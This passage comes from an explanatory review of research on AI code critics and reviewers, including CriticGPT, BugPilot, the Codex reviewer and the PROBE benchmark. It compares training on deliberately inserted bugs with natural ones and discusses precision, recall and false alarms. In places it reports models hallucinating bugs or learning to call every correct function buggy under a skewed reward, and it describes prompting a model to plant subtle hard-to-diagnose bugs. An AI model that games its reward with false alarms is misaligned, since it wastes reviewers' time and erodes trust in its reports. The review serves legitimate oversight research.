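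That rise could still include both real discoveries and mistakes. To separate them, specialists would have to check the disputed complaints independently, for example by running the code or looking up the facts. The researchers could also include critiques they knew were false and count how often reviewers accepted them.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a blind check of this sort on a different task. They had several language models relabel 640 examples from four text datasets whose labels recorded whether one text was factually consistent with another. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They agreed with the models in 28% to 62% of these cases, depending on the dataset. Models can therefore find many real mistakes in people's ratings even when the judges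 can't be swayed by the models' answers, which makes it more plausible that a good part of CriticGPT's 24% was real.

Even a perfect control for persuasion wouldn't show whether training on inserted bugs had helped, because McAleese and colleagues don't report the same test with ChatGPT as the critic. With a suitable prompt, ChatGPT might have found many of the same errors. The test measures detection, mostly on prose and other material very different from the tampered Python programs used in training. It is encouraging that a critic trained on code was useful there at all.

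### Reviewing the best critiques first

McAleese and colleagues also used the reward model to score each critique, and had people review the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first. Reviewers were more likely to find a problem in these answers, and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. The paper gives no figures for either effect.

Here the scores compare critiques of different answers, rather than several critiques of one answer, as in the search procedure. A developer with time for only a few hundred reviews can therefore check the answers most likely to contain a fault, but real errors with low-scoring critiques stay in the data.

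Nahum and colleagues similarly found that the more confident the models were in disagreeing with a label, the more often they were right. When confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

The ranking result is modest evidence that the reward model had learned something general about good critiques. The critique ratings it was trained on were for critiques of programs, most of them tampered with, yet its scores were informative about natural errors in other kinds of answers. Its training on ordinary ChatGPT comparisons could explain much of this. Reviewers also saw the critiques, so some of the higher yield could be because high-scoring critiques were more convincing.

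### Choosing between two competition solutions

The competition experiment had a better ground truth. McAleese and colleagues used problems similar to those in CodeContests, DeepMind's collection of programming-contest problems, each with a suite of tests. They sampled many solutions from GPT-4 and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. The bugs were GPT-4's own, and a solution that failed the tests counted as wrong whether or not a person had noticed the bug.

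Contractors saw both solutions, with one critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution. They couldn't run the code. The critiques came from an early model the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure. They seemed to help slightly, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

This design penalises false alarms directly, because a false complaint about the correct solution can lead a contractor to choose the wrong one. Suppose a contractor simply trusts the critic. If it reports a serious bug in only one solution, the contractor picks the other, and otherwise the contractor guesses. The chance of picking correctly is then:

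```
50% + (share of failing solutions flagged − share of passing solutions flagged) / 2
```

A critic that flags 90% of failing solutions and 80% of passing ones has an accuracy of 55%, while one that flags 30% of failing solutions and 5% of passing ones has an accuracy of 62.5%. The paper doesn't report how often CriticGPT flagged each kind, so it's unclear how much false complaints contributed to the poor result.

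In the flawless-answer experiment, the 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT flagged, so it could miss any number of faulty answers without lowering its score. In the competition experiment, a missed bug left the contractor with no help on that pair. A critic that finds a small share of naturally occurring faults could therefore score well in the first experiment and be nearly useless for choosing between competition solutions.

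The difficulty of the faults probably differed too. A rater who calls an answer flawless may just have been careless, and a second rater sometimes disagreed without help. For the competition test, McAleese and colleagues looked for problems on which people would struggle to tell the two solutions apart. This avoids a bias towards bugs that people notice but introduces one towards bugs that they find hard.

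### Many attempts at a solution, one at a critique

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics couldn't spot these bugs because finding the solutions took much more computing than writing the critiques. GPT-4 might need 100 attempts on average to solve a problem, while a critic of similar ability has one attempt to work out what is wrong with a failing solution, which may require knowing how to solve the problem. They didn't study in any depth whether more computing would have helped the critics.

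Later results fit this explanation. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a similar choice without any people involved. The models read two solutions to a contest problem, one passing and one failing, and picked the correct one without running either. Each pair appeared twice, with the order swapped, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, were right 58% and 53% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length first, scored 79% and 82%.

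An early GPT-4 critic, which also didn't reason at length, may have provided little useful information to the contractors. The newer models differ from the older ones in more than the length of their reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also right on only 62% of the hardest pairs, though Jiang and colleagues chose those pairs because strong models had tended to misjudge them.

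More critiques can also help if the critic is good enough. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used contest problems to train a critic without inserted bugs. The critic read a model's solution and wrote a critique, the model revised its solution, and the critic earned a reward if the revision passed the tests. The critic and the model both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model. The table shows the share of CodeContests solutions that passed when the critic had no access to the tests.

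| Critic | Before any critique | After one round | After up to five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder without critic training | 7.9% | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with critic training | 7.9% | 11.8% | 16.2% |

Each round also gives the model another attempt at the problem, but extra rounds with the untrained critic added little, so attempts alone don't explain the improvement. Bad critiques also led the model to break solutions that were originally correct: about 23% of them after one round with the untrained critic, compared with about 11% with the trained critic.

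Xie and colleagues measured how well programs were repaired, and a critique that helps a model fix a program might not help a person choose between two programs. But their trained critic improved results with a single critique per solution, so one critique is sometimes enough for natural bugs in contest code.

### What the failure implies about transfer

The competition result suggests that practice on subtle inserted bugs may not prepare a critic for subtle natural ones. A contractor who tampers with a program changes part of it and can describe the change. A failing contest solution may instead use a method that can't work, which leaves no single faulty line to quote. Tampered programs would give a critic little practice with such failures.

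But McAleese and colleagues report results for only one critic, so they can't show whether training it on inserted bugs helped, hurt or made no difference. An untrained critic might have done even worse.

The critic was also an early version that lacked the search procedure and was probably trained without some of the later, harder tampered programs. Nobody reported testing the finished system on the competition pairs.

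Judging a critic by a single critique could also understate its ability. A critic with a 10% chance of finding a certain bug in each critique has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in 20 independent critiques. Someone would then have to pick the right complaint out of 20 critiques, many of them wrong. The reward model's scores might help, but McAleese and colleagues didn't try this on these problems.

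The ban on running code made the contractors' job harder too. Even if a critique named an input on which a program failed, they had to trace the program by hand within 20 minutes, so a correct critique may not have convinced them.

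## Training on deliberate bugs compared with accidental ones

OpenAI never trained two critics that differed only in where their bugs came from. Sonwane and colleagues made a similar comparison in BugPilot, but it bears on critics only indirectly. They trained agents, which are language models that work in steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. The agents learned to repair code rather than critique it, and a model inserted the bugs, as McAleese and colleagues had suggested for CriticGPT. Each agent received a description of the bug it had to fix, so it never had to decide whether the code was faulty, and the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

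### One agent, two instructions

Sonwane and colleagues took 128 open-source Python projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in them in two ways:

1. For BugInstruct, they told it to plant a subtle bug. The bug had to make an existing test fail, but a programmer shouldn't be able to diagnose it just by reading the code or the error message.
2. For FeatAdd, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. They then ran the project's existing tests and kept the result as a bug if any test failed.

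BugInstruct produces inserted bugs, and FeatAdd produces natural ones. In both cases, a language model then wrote a bug report from the output of the failed tests.

A test can fail even when the code is correct. In one of the paper's examples, the agent added a category of technology terms to Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses, and a test failed because it compared the library's categories with a fixed list. In another, the change improved the contrast of a colour scheme, and the test failed with a message of congratulations and a request to update the stored values. Both tests may have been out of date, and an agent that trains on such examples could learn to remove a good feature. It's unclear how common these cases are.

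FeatAdd also misses any mistake that no existing test detects. It depends on the agent making mistakes, so Sonwane and colleagues expect it to become less useful as models improve.

### A difference of ten tasks in 500

The agents learned by imitation. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to repair the bugs, and Sonwane and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on records of the successful attempts. The model first trained on 5,621 repairs from two existing collections. R2E-Gym recreates bugs by undoing developers' edits, and SWE-smith inserts bugs using scripts and language models. Copies of the model then trained on about 1,200 more repairs, each copy using bugs from a different source.

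The agents were evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 natural bugs from open-source Python projects that somebody noticed and a developer fixed. Each agent attempted the whole set three times, and tests determined whether its repairs worked.

| Additional training | Average score | Tasks solved per run | Solved in all three runs | Solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.87% | 249 | 185 | 319 |
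| Deliberate bugs (BugInstruct) | 49.87% | 249 | 165 | 325 |
| SWE-smith | 50.53% | 253 | 183 | 323 |
| Developers' edits (R2E-Gym) | 50.73% | 254 | 183 | 318 |
| Accidental bugs (FeatAdd) | 51.93% | 260 | 197 | 322 |

Training on accidental bugs raised the average score by about ten tasks, while training on deliberate bugs did not raise it. The score was also about seven tasks higher with accidental bugs than with SWE-smith's bugs, and about six higher than with developers' edits.

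The last two columns suggest that training on accidental bugs mainly made the agent more consistent. The agent trained on accidental bugs solved 197 tasks in every run, 32 more than the agent trained on deliberate bugs. But the agent trained on deliberate bugs solved slightly more tasks at least once, so training on accidental bugs doesn't seem to have helped the agent solve many new tasks.

A gap of ten tasks could also be due to chance. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* puts the standard error of a comparison between two models on this test at around 2 percentage points. Averaging three runs would reduce that to about 1.2 points at best. The gap between accidental and deliberate bugs is 2.1 points, or 1 to 1.8 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two. Sonwane and colleagues also repeated only the test, not the training, and repeating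 the training might have changed the order of the sources.

The results for a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model give more reason for caution. Imitating repairs of accidental bugs lowered its score from 41.13% to 40.40%, or about four tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts the repairs itself and earns a reward when the tests pass, raised the score to 42.20%, or about five tasks above the original. Sonwane and colleagues report that both methods helped this model, but their detailed results don't support this for imitation. They didn't report training it on BugInstruct's bugs, so there is no second comparison of deliberate and accidental bugs.

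They also trained the larger model with reinforcement learning, and it reached 52.40%. Their best score, 54.60%, came from training by imitation on all the repairs except those of BugInstruct's bugs. Neither experiment has a matching run with deliberate bugs.

### How natural the accidental bugs were

Sonwane and colleagues attribute the advantage of accidental bugs to their resemblance to real ones. To check the resemblance, they had a language model sort bugs from each source into ten types. FeatAdd's bugs were spread fairly evenly across the types, much like those in SWE-bench and R2E-Gym. SWE-smith's were disproportionately logic errors. Most of BugInstruct's either left stored information out of date or changed an object that other code was still using. (The repeated list in OpenAI's example of tampering is a bug of the second type.)

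But the BugInstruct prompt had recommended those types of bug. It suggested, for example, sharing one list between several objects, changing nested data far from where the effect appears, and keeping global state that affects later calls. A prompt that asked for other types would probably have produced a different mix. The experiment therefore partly tests this prompt, and a more varied set of deliberate bugs might have done better.

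By size, the accidental bugs look much less natural. This table compares the average patches, meaning the recorded changes to the code:

| | SWE-bench Verified | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added | 6 | 12 | 416 |

FeatAdd's patches are about eleven times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, partly because the prompt specified a complex feature with related changes in at least two files. The comparison exaggerates the difference in bug size. A FeatAdd patch contains the whole feature, and slightly more than half its lines are documentation, so the mistake itself may be small. The SWE-bench patches are presumably developers' fixes, which can be short even when a large change introduced the bug.

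*SWE-at-Scale*, which proposes a rival method, also rates FeatAdd's bugs as highly realistic, but it argues that FeatAdd is much less likely to produce a usable bug because nobody can control whether adding a feature will break anything.

### Harder bugs as an alternative explanation

The two kinds of bug also differed in difficulty. Sonwane and colleagues measured how often three models could repair bugs from each source:

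| | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The paper describes FeatAdd's bugs as the hardest for all three models, but the deliberate bugs were harder for GPT-4o. This would make sense if the two kinds of bug require different skills. BugInstruct's bugs were meant to require a programmer to run and inspect the code to diagnose them, while a FeatAdd bug may be anywhere in hundreds of lines of new code.

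Accidental bugs were clearly harder for the two stronger models, so the advantage of training on these bugs could come from their difficulty instead of their origin. The training data included only bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 had repaired, but the repairs of accidental bugs may still have been more instructive. A fairer comparison would match deliberate and accidental bugs by difficulty, type and patch size before training.

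A large patch might also make a bug harder to repair without making it harder for a critic to notice.

### Inserted bugs that helped with real issues

Inserted bugs may still be useful for training, despite BugInstruct's poor result. In Self-Play SWE-RL, one model learns both to insert bugs and to repair them. To insert a bug, it removes code from a project or undoes past changes, then weakens the tests so that they no longer detect the damage. When repairing the bug, it sees the original tests and has to make them pass.

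If the repair fails, the faulty attempt stays in the code, and the result becomes a new bug for the model to repair from a fresh start. These recycled bugs combine the original deliberate damage with accidental errors from an attempt to write correct code.

This method raised the model's score on natural bugs by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (52 more tasks) and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro (about 57 more of its 731 tasks). The model also did better than the same starting model trained on issue descriptions and tests that came from people, which suggests that natural bugs are not always the better training material.

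Other differences could explain the result, though. The model kept generating new bugs as it improved, and it did worse when the researchers trained it only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs. None of their comparisons leaves out the recycled repairs, so it's unclear whether they contributed.

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent insert bugs into machine-learning projects wherever it found the changes plausible. They kept a bug only if it crashed the program or clearly reduced its performance. A human expert considered 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real projects. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the inserted bugs, then tested it on natural bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues.

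| Training on inserted bugs | Score | Issues resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | 73 |
| Easy tasks only | 17.0% | 51 |
| Hard tasks only | 22.0% | 66 |
| Easy, medium and hard tasks | 33.0% | 99 |

The full course improved repair of natural bugs, and the gain of 26 issues is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on easy tasks alone made the model worse than it was before training. But the full course used 2,724 demonstrations from stronger models, compared with 936 for the easy course and 628 for the hard one, so either its variety or its larger number of demonstrations could explain the improvement.

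The training method also mattered. The model resolved 18.3% of the issues after the imitation stage of the full course, and reinforcement learning raised this to 33.0%.

Wu, Qiang and colleagues didn't train a model on natural bugs for comparison, but their scores with inserted bugs span 16 percentage points, while the gap between accidental and deliberate bugs in BugPilot is 2 points. Although the models and tests differ, a developer choosing training data should probably pay at least as much attention to difficulty and training method as to whether the bugs are deliberate.

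### Models trained to find bugs

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs on a task closer to a critic's. Its model reads a programming problem and a faulty program, then writes a test consisting of an input and the output it expects from a correct program. The model succeeds if the expected output is right and the faulty program crashes or gives a different output.

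As the model improved, it needed harder bugs to practise on, meaning wrong programs that passed its latest test. In one version, GPT-4o-mini wrote such programs on purpose. In the other, GPT-4o-mini tried to solve each problem several times, and the researchers picked out wrong attempts that happened to pass.

They tested both versions of the model on 911 programs that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong without being asked to. The version trained with accidental bugs exposed the fault in 36.22% of them, compared with 32.71% for the version trained with deliberate bugs. The difference is small, about 32 programs, but it concerns finding natural bugs rather than repairing them, so it bears more directly on critics than BugPilot does. The two versions may also have been trained on different numbers of harder bugs, because suitable accidental ones were scarce and sampling found them only about 17% of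 the time with up to ten attempts.

Every program in the evaluation was faulty, so there is no false-positive rate. But about a quarter of the tests in the main version of ATGen had the wrong expected output, which would make a correct program look faulty.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) examines a verifier, a model that accepts or rejects proposed programs. The researchers checked it on errors that were progressively less like those in its training:

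| Source of the wrong programs | Share rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Kinds of alteration used in training | 91% |
| Other kinds of alteration | 84% |
| A program generator excluded from training | 79% |
| Failed repairs by independent systems | 74% |

The failed repairs are natural errors. In that test, the verifier accepted 78% of correct alternatives, a false-positive rate of 22%. The natural errors may have been harder, since every version of the verifier did worse on the less familiar errors.

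A separate experiment comes closer to measuring transfer. Replacing the untrained verifier with the trained one, while keeping the same model to propose repairs, raised the share of correct selections from 52% to 66%. The training as a whole evidently helped with natural errors, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on inserted errors.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge short Python functions, half of them correct and half mutants. One mutant calculates a term of an arithmetic progression using `n - 2` instead of `n - 1`. A model could call a function correct, or call it buggy and give an input that exposes the bug. The reported code tests use only held-out mutants and correct functions, so they don't show whether the training helps models catch natural bugs.

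Training on mutants can easily produce false alarms. When a confirmed bug earned about four times as much reward as a verdict of "correct", the models flagged 93% and 87% of the mutants as buggy, but also 55% and 48% of the correct functions. When the ratio was a little under three, they flagged only 21% and 22% of the correct functions. In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov left correct functions out of the reinforcement learning, and within 30 training steps the model was calling every correct function buggy.

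## Reviewers tested on bugs that developers acted on

Developers also identify natural bugs in their ordinary work, for example when they change code after reading a reviewer's comment or fix a fault that has been in a project for years. OpenAI evaluated the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, by counting code changes that developers made after reading review comments. PROBE, a benchmark from October 2026, instead tests whether models can find bugs that developers later fixed.

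Both deal with whole repositories, meaning all the files in a software project. Neither compares reviewers trained with and without inserted bugs, so they measure how well reviewers perform on natural bugs but not whether training on inserted bugs helps.

### What the Codex reviewer added to CriticGPT

OpenAI's Codex reviewer reads pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project, whereas CriticGPT read a request and one short block of Python. A change can look correct on its own and still break a function in another file, so the Codex reviewer can search the rest of the repository and run code to check for suspected bugs.

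Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment because it was built for simpler tasks. They write that the new reviewer needed reasoning, tools, context from the whole repository, and targets for precision and speed before developers would adopt it.

OpenAI has published little about the training. It wrote in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to review code and find critical flaws. Trębacz added in a talk on the team's work that the training was meant to make the model highlight issues that people would want fixed. None of these accounts mentions inserted bugs, so the reviewer's results can't count as evidence for or against training on them.

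OpenAI had experienced engineers rate review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code, and training for code review improved the results further. Better access to information therefore explains part of GPT-5-Codex's gain over GPT-5.

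### When a comment is worth making

McAleese and colleagues had found that critiques which catch more bugs also tend to contain more hallucinated ones. Trębacz and colleagues faced the same trade-off and chose to give up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They describe the value of a comment with this formula:

```
P(correct) × cost saved
  − cost of checking the comment
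  − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

The benefit of catching a bug is avoiding the harm it would have done. The developer has to check the comment whether or not it is right, so the time spent checking always counts in full. A false alarm can do further damage, for example if the developer changes code that already worked.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability of being correct at which a comment is worth making:

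```
(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)
```

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 20.

| Time the bug would cost | Comment is worth making if its chance of being right is above |
| --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 6% |
| 1 hour | 38% |
| 5 minutes | Never worth making |

A reviewer should therefore mention a possible disaster even when it is probably wrong, and leave out some complaints that are certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook. But the formula treats each review comment separately, and a developer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may not read the eleventh comment carefully.

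When a model's verdicts are used to train another model, no person has to check each complaint, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes. They warn against using one reviewer for both training and deployment. CriticGPT was built to help human raters, and false complaints waste their time too, so its situation is closer to that of a deployed reviewer.

### How often developers changed their code

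The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

Nobody established which pull requests contained bugs, so the 36% is neither a recall nor a false-positive rate. The 46% and 53% are closer to precision, but they depend on what developers choose to do as well as on whether the comments are right. The rate may be lower for Codex's code because the reviewer makes more mistakes about it, or because people who had Codex write a change care less about polishing it and abandon it instead of correcting it.

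Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. This is much higher than the share of comments that led to changes, perhaps because most developers who don't act on a comment leave no reaction.

### Why a code change is an imperfect label

A developer can change code in response to a comment that doesn't identify a bug. The comment may concern style, or the developer may follow bad advice because that is easier than arguing. Developers often used Codex to help make the changes, so some may have passed a comment to it without examining the comment closely.

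Developers also leave real bugs unfixed. Trębacz said in her talk that she had several times thought a Codex comment on her own old code was wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right. A less patient developer would have dismissed those comments, and the bugs would have counted as false alarms. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to rate comments also had trouble, because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it.

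*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers of open-source Python projects responded to comments from three coding agents. The study counted a comment as resolved if somebody had marked its GitHub thread as resolved. By this measure, developers resolved 54.8% of 2,267 comments from Codex.

The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments from the three agents. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice, and often already acted on it, but nobody had marked the thread as resolved. In another 25, the developer had put off the suggestion. Only 67 involved incorrect suggestions, while 112 concerned code the developer had deliberately written that way. Most unresolved comments received no reply, so these discussions may not be typical, but they show that an unresolved comment is often not a false alarm.

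Even a change to the right line may not repair the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer adds a check for negative numbers, so the function now rejects −3, but it still accepts zero. A later edit to another function can also bring back a bug that the developer had fully repaired.

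Alenezi used artificial histories of small Python programs to test how misleading such signs can be. One simple rule treated a problem as resolved once the commented line had changed. Among the versions that still had the problem, it marked 72.9% as resolved. The histories deliberately included partial and failed repairs, so this isn't an estimate of how often the rule would fail in real projects.

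### Newer figures for the Codex reviewer

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 AI review tools on public GitHub projects. A language model listed each tool's suggestions and the problems that the developer addressed after the review, then matched the two lists. Precision was the share of the tool's suggestions that matched an addressed problem, and recall was the share of addressed problems that matched a suggestion.

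In spring 2026, the Codex reviewer had about 67% precision and about 34% recall. CodeRabbit, a rival that comments more freely, had 55% precision and 50% recall. The Codex figures fit OpenAI's decision to favour precision, but they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 53%, because Zhang and colleagues studied different projects and a later version of the reviewer, and left out pull requests on which nobody commented or changed anything after the review.

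The recall figure covers only problems that somebody dealt with before the code was merged, so a bug that both the developer and the reviewer missed doesn't lower it.

Zhang and colleagues also had experts judge 150 comments from 11 tools without knowing how the developers had responded. The experts thought 60.7% of the comments identified real issues. Tools the experts rated highly also tended to have higher precision according to developers' actions, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean identical rankings). Developers' actions therefore seem good enough to rank tools roughly, though any single action can mislead. The Codex reviewer wasn't among the 11 tools, so its 67% hasn't been checked this way. Two of the researchers behind the benchmark work for companies whose tools it ranks.

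### Finding issues that people had already confirmed

Code changes after a comment can't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected human-verified comments that an earlier review model had made on OpenAI's own code. They checked how many of these known issues the newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found with limited compute.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small budget. But its recall was consistently lower on code that Codex wrote than on code that people wrote, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank.

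The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. The known issues in Codex's code might also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that human-written code and Codex's code may differ in how hard they are to verify. They conclude from developers' responses that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The recall results are still a reason to keep checking this, because Codex writes a growing share of the code.

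Reviewers tested on a set of confirmed issues also get no credit for new discoveries. Suppose a set contains 10 known issues and two reviewers each find 8 of them. One reports nothing else, while the other also finds 5 real bugs that nobody had noticed. Both have a recall of 80%, but if every unlisted report counts as a false alarm, the better reviewer's precision is only 8/13, or 62%. Somebody would have to investigate the 5 new reports to confirm them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this problem for reviewers that are given more time to think.

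The test set also leaves out any type of bug that the earlier model never noticed, so a newer reviewer that misses the same bugs can still score well.

### Searching whole repositories for bugs that were later fixed

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a list of bugs that didn't depend on any reviewer's comments. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, then looked at what their maintainers, the people responsible for each project, fixed over the next 18 months:

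1. A language model sorted through 13,254 recorded changes and picked out 4,296 that fixed a bug.
2. It extracted the separate bugs from each change, since one change can fix several.
3. Software traced the affected lines back to the January 2025 version, and a coding agent checked whether the bug was already there.
4. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,457 bugs.

These are natural bugs that somebody noticed and thought worth fixing. The list has some errors. One of the researchers checked 100 entries and rejected 12, while an agent checked the whole list and rejected 8.5%. The two often disagreed about which entries were wrong, so Paina and colleagues kept every entry.

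They then asked ten general-purpose models to find bugs in the January 2025 versions, without access to later changes or the internet. They didn't train the models or discuss whether the models' developers had used inserted bugs in training.

When a model examined a whole project in one session, it found less than 1% of the listed bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and had the model review each group separately, while letting it consult the rest of the project. Recall rose roughly tenfold. Another model compared each report with the listed bugs and counted a match if fixing one would also fix the other.

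| Model and reasoning effort | Reports | Recall | Precision against the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% |

The best recall on the full set was 20.8%, and the best precision was 8.1%. More reasoning raised recall mainly by producing more reports, while precision hardly changed. Running a model several times also raised recall, with five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together finding 26.7% of the listed bugs.

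### Most of the unlisted reports were real

Paina and colleagues checked whether the reports that matched nothing on the list were false alarms, as a precision of 7% would normally imply. They took 100 reports from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of four AI judges, three of which were among the nine models. The judges had to try to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 84% of the reports that matched nothing on the list.

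So of 100 typical reports, about 7 match a listed bug, and by the panel's verdicts, around 78 of the other 93 are also real. Precision is 7% if we count only listed bugs as correct, and about 85% if we also accept the panel's verdicts.

The panel may be somewhat generous. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed 147 of those 180. Whenever both reached a verdict and disagreed, the panel had accepted the report and the researcher had rejected it. The researcher still confirmed 57% of the reports as real, eight times the share that matched the list.

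The panel confirmed 95% of GPT-5.4's reports but only 64% of Claude Sonnet 5's, a much wider gap than in their precision against the list, which was 6.9% and 5.8%. PROBE can't provide a false-positive rate because nobody knows which parts of the projects are free of bugs. The closest substitute is the share of reports that the panel rejected.

### Different bugs, as well as missing ones

The list is incomplete partly because 18 months isn't long enough for maintainers to fix everything. Paina and colleagues estimate, from how the rate of fixes changed over time, that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A reviewer that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26–47% when scored against the 2,457 bugs on the list.

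The models' precision was far below that, so the short period can't be the whole explanation. If the models find later-fixed bugs as often as earlier-fixed ones, about 21–27% of their reports would match something maintainers fix within ten years. More than two-thirds of the real bugs they report would still be there.

Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs into 33 types, and found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled the maintainers. These are some of the largest differences:

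| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of models' reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled special value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Supported kind of input that the code forgets to handle | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

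The models more often reported mistakes visible in a few lines of code, while maintainers more often fixed omissions, which are harder to see because there is no faulty line to find. Bugs that appear only on a particular platform or software version made up 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 4.7% of the models' reports. Bugs that a person has to notice on the screen made up 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the reports. This is probably because people come across bugs by using the software, whereas the models mainly read its code.

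Even within one type, the models and the maintainers tended to find different bugs. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as a run did with the maintainers' fixes.

Wrong comparisons are also among the easiest bugs for a script to insert, but PROBE gives no evidence that training on such bugs caused the models' preference.

### Reading low precision against a known list

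Low precision against a list of known bugs can mean that some of the reviewer's reports are false, that the list is incomplete, or both. The only way to find out is to check a random sample of the unlisted reports. For Claude Sonnet 5, over a third of the sampled reports were false, so we can't assume that unlisted reports are generally correct.

Lists made by experts are incomplete too. Zhang and colleagues also tested review tools on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. The experts' list left out 41 problems that at least three independent tools reported, including an off-by-one error that ten tools found. Several tools can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a problem is real, but the researchers checked the most frequently reported problems by hand and confirmed that many were real bugs.

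A real bug may still not be worth reporting. If a developer needed 10 minutes to check each of GPT-5.6 Sol's 8,285 reports, checking them all would take about 1,400 hours. Under Trębacz and colleagues' formula, many of those reports would be worth making only if the bugs did enough harm to justify that time. The maintainers hadn't fixed these bugs, but that is only weak evidence that some were minor, because maintainers can't fix a serious bug they don't know about.

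## Reviewers tested on bugs that failing tests reveal

A failing test can expose a bug that no developer has noticed. Two studies from November 2026 use failing tests to identify bugs that language models made while trying to write correct code. OpenAI's contest-code experiment identified bugs the same way, but the newer studies also report how often reviewers flagged correct programs.

Both studies also tested their reviewers on some inserted bugs, which helps show how well a good score on inserted bugs predicts a good score on natural ones. But neither study trained a critic, so neither measures whether training on inserted bugs transfers to natural ones.

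### Two kinds of bug in the same hardware designs

Yasir Mahmud built *RTLReviewBench* to test whether language models can review hardware code. This code, written in languages such as Verilog, describes how a chip's signals change with each tick of its clock. The model reads a specification and one module, a self-contained part of a design, and judges whether the module is correct without running it.

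Most of the bugs come from modules collected in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026). Language models wrote these modules from specifications, and the modules compiled but failed their tests. Zhu and Ranawat also made mutants of correct modules, for instance by swapping `+` and `-` or `==` and `!=`.

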